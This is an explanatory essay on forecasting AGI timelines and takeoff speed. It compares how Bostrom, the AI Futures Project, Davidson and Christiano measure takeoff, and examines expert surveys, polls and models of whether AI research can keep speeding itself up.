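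Katja Grace wrote for AI Impacts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. Adamczewski advises against reporting only the 50% date. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20% chance) and probable by 2103 (80% chance).

### What an outsider should believe

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this much disagreement should lead people to adopt "broad timelines", forecasts that spread their probability over a wide range of years. Someone who confidently expects AGI within five years, or confidently rules it out, has to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people on the other side are seeing things more clearly. Ord says that between real equals, the other side sees things more clearly half of the time.

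Ord adds that many individual experts also have broad forecasts. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for early dates, has a middle 80% that runs from 2027 to some year after 2050 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

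Ord thinks it is reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which means averaging their probabilities. Ben could average his forecast with Ana's in the same way. If he thinks she is as likely to be right as he is, the probability he gives to AGI by 2030 should rise from 2% to 13.5%, and the probability he gives to AGI by 2040 should fall from 90% to 76%. His median date would change by less than a year, but emergency plans he would have refused to fund at 2% might now be worth funding.

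The argument is weaker if the people who disagree aren't equals. At least a quarter of the forecasts in Adamczewski's pooled analysis give full automation a 100% chance by 2103, and one reader took this as a sign that the respondents weren't really experts on the question. An outsider who mixes in every such forecast gets a broad curve partly because some people answered carelessly. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records would help, but the outsider would then have to judge the experts.

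A mixture can also be too broad because forecasters define the milestone differently. Ord's example of a short timeline comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example of a long timeline is Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The different milestones may explain some of the gap. Ord warns about such comparisons, but defends using a loose milestone because a precise one, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, makes forecasters worry about the last 1% of jobs instead of the changes that matter.

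A specialist might also reasonably give other people's views less weight. One person who replied to Ord put a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account widened that forecast only slightly and made its median slightly later. A specialist who has found mistakes in the opposing arguments has a reason to keep their own forecast. But specialists on the other side can claim the same, and an outsider can't tell which of them has found real mistakes.

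Ord's advice therefore suits outsiders better than specialists. An outsider with no independent view of the evidence has little reason to be more certain than a weighted average of the experts' full probability distributions for the same milestone, with less weight on experts who repeat one another. For specialists, the advice is more of a challenge to explain why equally well-informed experts who disagree with them are wrong.

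People who accept broad timelines can still disagree about what to do. The person who replied to Ord agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range, but thought most people should work on the early scenarios because those are more dangerous and fewer people will have prepared for them. Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk undervalue slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of its expected value.

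## What takeoff speed measures

The usefulness of Ord's slow book also depends on what happens after transformative AI. A book published a year after transformative AI arrives could still help if superintelligence were ten years away, but would be useless if superintelligence followed within months. Forecasters measure takeoff speed in at least four ways, and the same course of events can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

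### Capability

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff as the time between machines reaching human-level intelligence and reaching superintelligence. As AI Impacts summarises his scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The moderate category includes both eight months and eight years, so the scale can't distinguish most of today's forecasts from one another.

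AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there may be no clear date on which it becomes "human-level". Bostrom's measure also leaves out any effect on the economy and everything that happens before human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of narrower milestones. The definitions below come from it, except for the wording of the automated coder definition, which comes from the group's August 2026 update.

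| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Code so well that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automate AI research, choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
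| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group measures the gaps between researchers in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be nine above the median. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good. The definition is precise, but nobody could check whether an AI meets it by comparing the AI with real people.

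AI Futures Project usually measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence, and Eli Lifland calls it fast if it takes less than a year. But the group's August update also gives forecasts for a shorter period, from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "takeoff" for the time after the superhuman AI researcher arrives. If that researcher arrives eight months into a takeoff that lasts a year by AI Futures Project's usual measure, the takeoff would last only four months by METR's.

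The starting milestone has also changed. The group's model for *AI 2027* began with a "superhuman coder", which had to be as productive as an AI company whose coders all matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. The new milestone, an automated coder, can be much less efficient. It should therefore arrive sooner, which would make the measured takeoff longer even if events were the same.

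These milestones don't measure whether anyone outside the AI companies uses the systems. The group says its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. Because its forecasts now exclude deliberate slowdowns, a two-year government pause between milestones would lengthen the real takeoff without proving the forecast wrong.

### Automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from an earlier point. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so part of a plumber's work counts.

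"Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the tasks. The measured period might therefore not begin when a company builds one brilliant but very expensive system. It can begin without anyone losing a job, because the measure concerns what AI could automate.

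Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold might reflect a single success, such as driverless vehicles, and AI might already have transformed the world by the time it reached 50%. He estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. This is a fifth of what goes to labour, which is roughly half of the world's output of about $100 trillion.

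He also considered measuring how many years economic growth would take to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Growth is much easier to measure than the share of tasks that AI could automate. But AI could become vastly more capable while bottlenecks elsewhere delayed or limited its effect on growth.

Davidson chose an early start because he thinks the bigger disagreement is over the period before human-level AI, when weaker systems may already have a huge impact. Three of his forecasts could each be quoted as his view of takeoff speed, depending on what is measured. His median is three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy to 100%. It is five years if he counts only tasks in hardware and software research, partly because AI may be able to automate 20% of those sooner. His best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's measure,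 is less than one year.

The measure has practical problems too. The list of tasks in the economy changes as people invent new kinds of work, and whether AI "can" do a task depends on how much people are willing to pay. The measured period also ends when AI can do all human cognitive work, so it leaves out any later progress to superintelligence.

### World output

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

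The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any history would pass, because if output doubles during 2034 and has not been shrinking, it also at least doubles over the four years from 2031 to 2034.

Christiano's test has a yes-or-no result and doesn't measure takeoff in years. Takeoff counts as slow whether the one-year doubling begins the day after the four-year doubling ends or a century later. The test in effect measures whether AI transforms the economy before growth becomes explosive.

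Even a takeoff that passes can be abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, and that its output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the figures run like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
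| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from 7% to 100% in three years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would take total output from 150 to 300. Output would have risen by only about half over the previous four years, so takeoff would count as fast. Fairly similar rates of AI growth can therefore produce either a slow or a fast takeoff.

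A company could also build a very powerful system and keep it to itself, with little effect on economic output. If AI then killed everyone while the economy was still growing at 5% a year, a one-year doubling would never happen, so the comparison could not be made.

Output is also hard to measure when prices change greatly. Suppose statisticians track a fixed basket of goods that costs $100, and AI makes $50 worth of those goods ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55. If those goods became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost just over $50, so the statistics would barely reflect the much larger advance.

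### One history by four measures

Suppose world output doubles between January 2029 and January 2033, growing by about 19% a year. It then grows by 40% during 2033 and doubles during 2034. An automated coder and human-level AI both arrive in January 2033, and superintelligence arrives in January 2034.

| Measure | What it observes | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Capability | Human-level AI, January 2033 | Superintelligence, January 2034 | One year, moderate |
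| AI Futures Project | Capability | Automated coder, January 2033 | Superintelligence, January 2034 | One year, which many would call fast |
| Davidson | Tasks AI could automate | 20% of cognitive tasks, date unknown | 100% of cognitive tasks, date unknown | Unknown |
| Christiano | World output | Four-year doubling ends in January 2033 | One-year doubling begins in January 2034 | Slow |

To use Davidson's measure, we would need to know when AI could first readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and when it could readily automate all of them. The second date could be later than the arrival of human-level AI, because there might be too few chips to replace every worker. If superintelligence arrived in January 2034 but there weren't enough chips until January 2035, takeoff by Davidson's measure would end a year later.

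Economic growth is a rough guide to the start date. By January 2030, output is about 15% higher than it would have been with growth of 3% a year. If AI caused the difference, it already contributes more than 10% of world output, the level Davidson associates with 20% automation. The period he measures has therefore probably started by then, and will last at least three years if AI can't do all cognitive tasks before January 2033.

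A change in how quickly businesses adopt AI could alone reverse Christiano's result. Suppose output grows by only 5% a year until January 2033, then by 40% and 100% as before. Output then rises by 62% over the four years before 2034, well short of doubling, so takeoff now counts as fast by his measure. The dates of the AI milestones are unchanged, and both capability measures still give one year.

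### Jumps, leads and dates

Takeoff speed is separate from continuity, which is whether AI improves in many small steps or makes a sudden jump. If AI reached human level in January 2033 and superintelligence that December, it might have improved a little every week, or it might have hardly improved until a single new method produced superintelligence. Takeoff would last a year in both cases.

Continuous progress can also be very fast. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares it to the side of Mount Everest, where the ground never rises much from one millimetre to the next but is still far too steep to ski down safely. Davidson's model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, yet about a tenth of the simulations that reach full automation by 2100 get there from 20% automation in under ten months.

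The difference between speed and continuity affects safety work, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats them under separate headings in its textbook. When users discover tricks that make a chatbot break its rules, developers can now block many of them, and in a slow takeoff they could keep doing so. In a fast takeoff, according to the textbook, they might have to block all such tricks before releasing a system, because it could soon become too powerful to change safely. A sudden jump in capabilities causes trouble even in a long takeoff, because tests on last month's model may not reveal what this month's model can do.

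Takeoff speed doesn't determine how far one project gets ahead of its rivals, but a faster takeoff makes a given lead more valuable. Suppose two companies need the same time to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, and one starts three months before the other. When the leader reaches superintelligence, its rival is three quarters of the way there if takeoff lasts a year, and 97.5% of the way if it lasts ten. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later, but he no longer expected any company to be as far ahead as the scenario's fictional OpenBrain.

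Timelines are separate too: if every event in the invented history happened twenty years later, all four measures would give the same results.

### Why "slow takeoff" misled readers

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that confusing a "slow" takeoff with a distant one wasted a great deal of time on LessWrong. It also expresses a fear that policymakers would make the same mistake and plan for the wrong future.

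A smooth takeoff, which people would call "slow", could even bring superintelligence sooner than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, companies use each improvement in AI to speed up further research, while in a sharp one, AI contributes little until near the end. Suppose that at the start of 2027, superintelligence is ten years of unaided human research away. If AI doubles the pace of research throughout, the work takes five years and ends at the start of 2032. If AI doesn't help until the work is nearly done, it ends in about 2037.

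The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". It also considers "continuous" and "discontinuous" acceptable, but probably too long for people to keep using. These terms are better for describing the shape of progress, but they don't indicate how long it will take. One commenter suggested separate terms for the takeoff ("rapid" or "gradual") and for when it begins ("soon" or "late").

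None of these pairs has fully replaced "slow" and "fast", which people still use for both shape and duration. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by giving a length of time and naming both milestones, as in "one year from an automated coder to superintelligence".

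## What surveys and polls report on takeoff

There seems to be no published poll of AI safety researchers on how long takeoff will last, by any of the four measures. The published results of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security include nothing on takeoff.

In the online discussion of the Summit results, one participant asked another for his median time from weak AGI to superintelligence, as a Metaculus question defines them. The second participant declined because he didn't want to work through the definitions and worried that the answer might depend on their details. He did say that his views on takeoff were close to the AI Futures Project's model, but that doesn't provide an independent estimate.

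### A gap between two dates

Two polls of forum readers come closest to a community result. The LessWrong census and the *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* each asked for the year of expert-level AI and the year of "the singularity". Subtracting one median from the other gives something that looks like a takeoff forecast:

| Poll | Expert-level tasks | "The singularity" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
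| LessWrong census, 2023 | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, about 2025–26 | 2035 | 2038.5 | 3.5 years |

The two forums have different users, and the difference between two medians can be far from the gap that a typical person expects, so we can't conclude that forum readers now expect a takeoff three times as fast. Suppose one reader answers 2028 and 2050, a second answers 2030 and 2031, and a third answers 2040 to both questions. The medians are 2030 and 2040, ten years apart, but the readers' own gaps are 22 years, one year and zero, so the median gap is one year.

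A pollster who kept the individual answers could calculate each person's gap, but the result would be hard to interpret because neither poll defined the singularity.

### What AI researchers expect after HLMI

Much better data exist for authors of AI papers. ESPAI has included three questions on takeoff since 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results for the survey's first three waves.

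In one question, respondents say how likely they think an argument is to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

The other two questions ask respondents to estimate the chance that global technological progress will be dramatically faster 2 and 30 years after HLMI, and the chance that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions by then.

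| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is broadly correct | Even chance (41–60%) | Even chance (41–60%) | Even chance (41–60%) |
| Dramatically faster progress, 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better AI, 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better AI, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

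Only one of the five medians changed between 2016 and 2023, while the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047. As a group, researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but their views on what would happen next stayed about the same, which a survey of timelines alone would not have shown.

The answers may be less stable than they appear. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so many could move from 10% to 15% before the median reached 20%. Each wave also had different respondents.

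The answers about vastly better AI imply a rough length for takeoff. In 2016, the median answer gave a 50% chance of such AI within 30 years of HLMI. In 2023, the median answers were 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30, which puts the 50% point somewhere between. That point falls about 24 years after HLMI if the chance rises by the same amount each year, or about 17 years after if it rises by the same amount each time the wait doubles.

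Both figures are far longer than Scott Alexander's median of four years between AGI and AI obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The comparison is uncertain because the milestones differ. ESPAI's starting point, HLMI, is harder to reach than his AGI, which should make its gap shorter, but its end point is also harder to reach, which should make the gap longer.

People who work on national security seem to expect a short gap too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. But "soon" could mean one year or ten, so this result can't be compared with numerical estimates.

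### Whether the answers fit together

The median ESPAI respondent gave only a 20% chance of dramatically faster progress two years after HLMI. A journalist could still misreport the survey's "even chance" as a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion.

The argument allows almost five years, which explains part of the difference. If the median chance of dramatically faster progress is 20% after 2 years and 80% after 30, linear interpolation gives 26% after five years, and interpolation on a logarithmic time scale gives 40%. If "dramatically" means something like tenfold, the higher figure implies close to an even chance of tenfold faster progress after five years.

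The rest may come from the word "could" in the argument. Suppose a researcher thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, she sees a 60% chance that the speed-up will happen within five years, since governments might intervene or chips might run short. Her estimate of the chance of a speed-up by this route is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, which is consistent with the other answers. The survey team likewise concluded that the median participant did not, overall, expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

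The takeoff answers fit less well with the dates for full automation of labour (FAOL). In the 2023 wave, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, which is thirty years before 2077. The median respondent gives AI a 60% chance of being vastly better than humans at all professions thirty years after HLMI. Assuming that the wait doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, vastly better AI has at least a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of existing by 2077. Cases where HLMI arrives after 2047 would add a few points.

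AI that is vastly better than people at all professions can do every job, so FAOL by 2077 must be at least as likely as AI of that kind by then. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in the 2110s, which puts it at about a third in 2077. Respondents therefore seem to leave almost no chance that machines in 2077 will be able to do every job without being vastly better than people at all of them. This check is rough because it mixes medians with averaged curves, but it suggests that the very late FAOL dates don't reflect a belief in slow takeoff. Few respondents could have noticed the tension, because most questions went to only some of them.

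### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviewers can ask people what they mean. Severin Field and two colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty-five (14%) agreed, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers found ten of the 25 through recommendations and through contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

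Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself by developing better AI, which would develop better AI in turn. But 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 14 participants doubted explosive growth without clearly rejecting recursive self-improvement. One company researcher, for example, thought people wrongly pictured self-improvement as something that nobody is doing today and that somebody will one day make work. He expected it to be much more gradual.

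Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 researchers interviewed said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. This overstates what the interviews support, because it counts everyone who didn't clearly dismiss self-improvement as saying an explosion was possible, and it leaves out the doubts. A reporter with the opposite bias could have written that 16 of the 25 were sceptical of explosive growth.

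Twenty participants also counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 people both held that view and expressed doubts about explosive growth. These views are compatible because the most common worry, found in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, which it could do without explosive growth.

The study defined an intelligence explosion in two ways. In the list of terms that participants heard, AI building better AI leads to "exponential growth". In the list of questions, it leads to explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". The first definition allows growth at almost any speed, since even something that doubles once a decade grows exponentially. The second describes a much more extreme event but doesn't specify a speed either.

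None of the 14 prepared questions was about how long takeoff would last, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the participants expected it to take months or decades. The counts are also uncertain, because Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts and no second reader checked his judgements.

The participants differed on how AI might come to automate research. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

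### What 22 co-authors could accept

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) brought together people from both sides of that divide. The 22 co-authors include the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Tom Davidson, who proposed measuring takeoff by the share of tasks that AI could automate. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

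They write that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, which "could" trigger an intelligence explosion. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and give no probability of an explosion.

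They calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation if research effort kept producing progress at the rate suggested by past data and nothing else got in the way. In ESPAI's argument, a tenfold speed-up could take almost five years, but it applies to technology as a whole. A co-author could accept the calculation while thinking its assumptions unlikely to hold.

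The same is true of the paper's main claim. Suppose 11 of the co-authors give an intelligence explosion a 10% chance in the next ten years and the other 11 give it 80%. All 22 can sign a claim that it "could" happen. They could also sign it if all of them thought 10%, or all of them thought 80%. A survey would distinguish these three groups, whose average probabilities are 45%, 10% and 80%.

The co-authors call for urgent preparation, including at the highest levels of government, so each presumably thinks an intelligence explosion has more than a negligible chance. The paper is therefore good evidence that prominent researchers in companies and universities take the possibility seriously. It doesn't show how likely they think an explosion is, or how common their view is, because people who think the chance is negligible would have had no reason to sign, and readers don't know how many others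 would have refused.

The co-authors also didn't have to agree on exactly what they were warning about. In a note, they call it "tricky" to say precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion and leave the problem to future work. Taken literally, "years into months or less" covers a wide range of speeds. Fitting two years of progress into eleven months requires only 2.2 times the normal pace, while fitting ten years into one month requires 120 times the normal pace.

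The lower end of that range may be close. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* puts the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier pace, which would fit two years of progress into between twelve and thirteen months. A reader who took the co-authors' definition literally might soon declare that the explosion had begun, but the co-authors evidently mean something more dramatic, since they describe a "qualitative shift" from recent progress. ESPAI's tenfold threshold is much further away.

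### Whether self-improvement already exists

In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, many respondents thought a related threshold was already behind them. Playtech gives these answers on when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 26.2% |
| Within two years | 21.4% |
| In 3 to 25 years | 35% |
| Never | 2.9% |

These add up to 85.5%, and the remaining 14.5% gave some other answer or none.

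Playtech describes self-improvement as an AI system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with "reduced" human involvement. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, another account of the poll, describes the human involvement as "minimal" and says a quarter of respondents thought such self-improvement was already "possible". Reduced involvement is much easier to achieve than minimal involvement, and self-improvement can be possible before anyone has achieved it. Neither account quantifies how much humans may still do.

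AI companies also disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously. Under the looser definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

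Recursive self-improvement, strictly defined, hasn't publicly happened. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Both descriptions are accurate, so researchers who agree about everything AI can do could still answer differently. If 100 researchers accepted both descriptions, but 26 read the question loosely and 74 read it strictly, 26% would say that recursive self-improvement exists. A pollster might report this as a deep division among experts, although the experts disagree only about what the term means. Some of the real respondents probably did hold different views of the technology, but the poll can't show how many.

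Other answers suggest that few of those who said recursive self-improvement "already exists" meant that a runaway process had produced something superhuman. Only 5.9% of respondents thought superintelligence existed. Since 27 people said recursive self-improvement existed and 23 said AGI did, at least four must have thought that AI could already improve itself but did not yet have the general abilities of a well-trained person.

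The sample is also weak. Nothing suggests that the 103 respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, and even if they were, the 95% margin of error on the 26.2% would be about 8.5 percentage points either way. Playtech warns that the poll doesn't represent a consensus of the scientific community. The respondents worked in areas ranging from AI alignment to planning and autonomous systems, so the result doesn't describe AI safety researchers in particular.

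A pollster could get a more useful answer by stating how much human help the AI systems would have, for example by asking, "If all the human researchers at the leading AI company stopped work today, how likely is it that its AI systems would produce a better successor within a year?"

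## Why the groups disagree

Two researchers might both put that probability near zero, one because she thinks today's AI systems can't choose good experiments and the other because he thinks the systems would soon run short of chips. Most of the dispute over timelines and takeoff is among five broad views, which rest on different assumptions of this kind.

### Five views and their dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect an abrupt takeoff but decline to say when. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it is easier to foresee where the race to superintelligence ends than how long it will take. Yudkowsky has long cited human evolution as a reason to expect abrupt gains. Human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the difference in ability is far greater, and only humans have developed the technology to reach the Moon.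 A modest improvement in an AI's design might likewise greatly increase what it can do.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expect AI to automate AI research first and most other work soon afterwards. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both have since moved their dates slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo again expects explosive self-improvement to begin in 2027.

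Paul Christiano expects change to be fast but continuous. He thinks that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will have built and sold a slightly worse one, so the economy should already be growing unusually fast. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. His recent warning about the next six months suggests that he now expects it sooner.

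Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, thinks that progress depends not only on better software but also on chips, power and data about how people do long and messy jobs, all of which take companies time to gather. Despite this late date, he has argued that AI able to replace workers throughout the economy could make it grow many times faster than it does today.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists largely outside the safety community. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades. They give no date for AGI because they doubt that reaching it would mark a sharp change. Yudkowsky and Soares also give no date, but they expect very different consequences.

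### Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast depends heavily on automated research speeding up progress faster than chips and staff can grow. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could slow down even if AI did all AI research, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

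The paper, published in September, asks when progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Its basic model is a loop. Better AI adds to research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI from the same chips. Progress is self-sustaining if

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1.

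Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper's estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. To keep progress at the same pace, research effort then has to double each time efficiency doubles.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. A 4.5-point improvement in AI must therefore double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

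Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

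The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only one input to research. If that work accounts for a third of research effort, then under a standard production formula, a fourfold gain in engineers' work yields a gain of about 59% in research, or 3% per point.

But the gain per point could also have risen recently without the average showing it. Suppose AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen. The gain would be about 5% for each of the first eight points and 13% for each of the last eight. The paper says the effect is probably increasing.

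The threshold is uncertain as well. Published estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from less than threefold to tenfold a year, and a different figure can reverse the conclusion:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 9 times | 0.5 | 31% |

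Under the second row's assumptions, 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but under the third row's it would be less than a third of what is needed.

Someone could reject an intelligence explosion and still expect AI to make progress much faster, because feedback below the threshold also speeds up growth. At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. In the model, if outside inputs keep growing steadily, efficiency then grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback.

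People who expect a fast takeoff can therefore treat the estimate as part of an upward trend. As further evidence, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in its comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. People who expect a slow takeoff can reply that even with a generous figure for productivity, the best available estimate is well short of the threshold.

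Both sides can cite the same fact as evidence. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers. But this growth also means research effort is increasing faster, so if efficiency isn't improving proportionally faster, the return to research has fallen.

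The main objection to self-sustaining progress is that research needs chips as well as ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work, and only 10% for final training runs. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips for their experiments. Better researchers might choose experiments more wisely, but nobody knows how much that would help. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

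Some algorithms also help only when a company trains very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

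Automated researchers may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to claims that AI gets only the low-hanging fruit by comparing an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and human work cost very roughly $2,500 for each further 1%. At that rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%. Six AI models with up to $10,000 to spend started from an already highly optimised version and made only small contributions.

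The contest is a hard test because other people had already found the easy improvements, while large AI companies may have many less-explored problems. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses possible shortages of data and computing but finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them. It does not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

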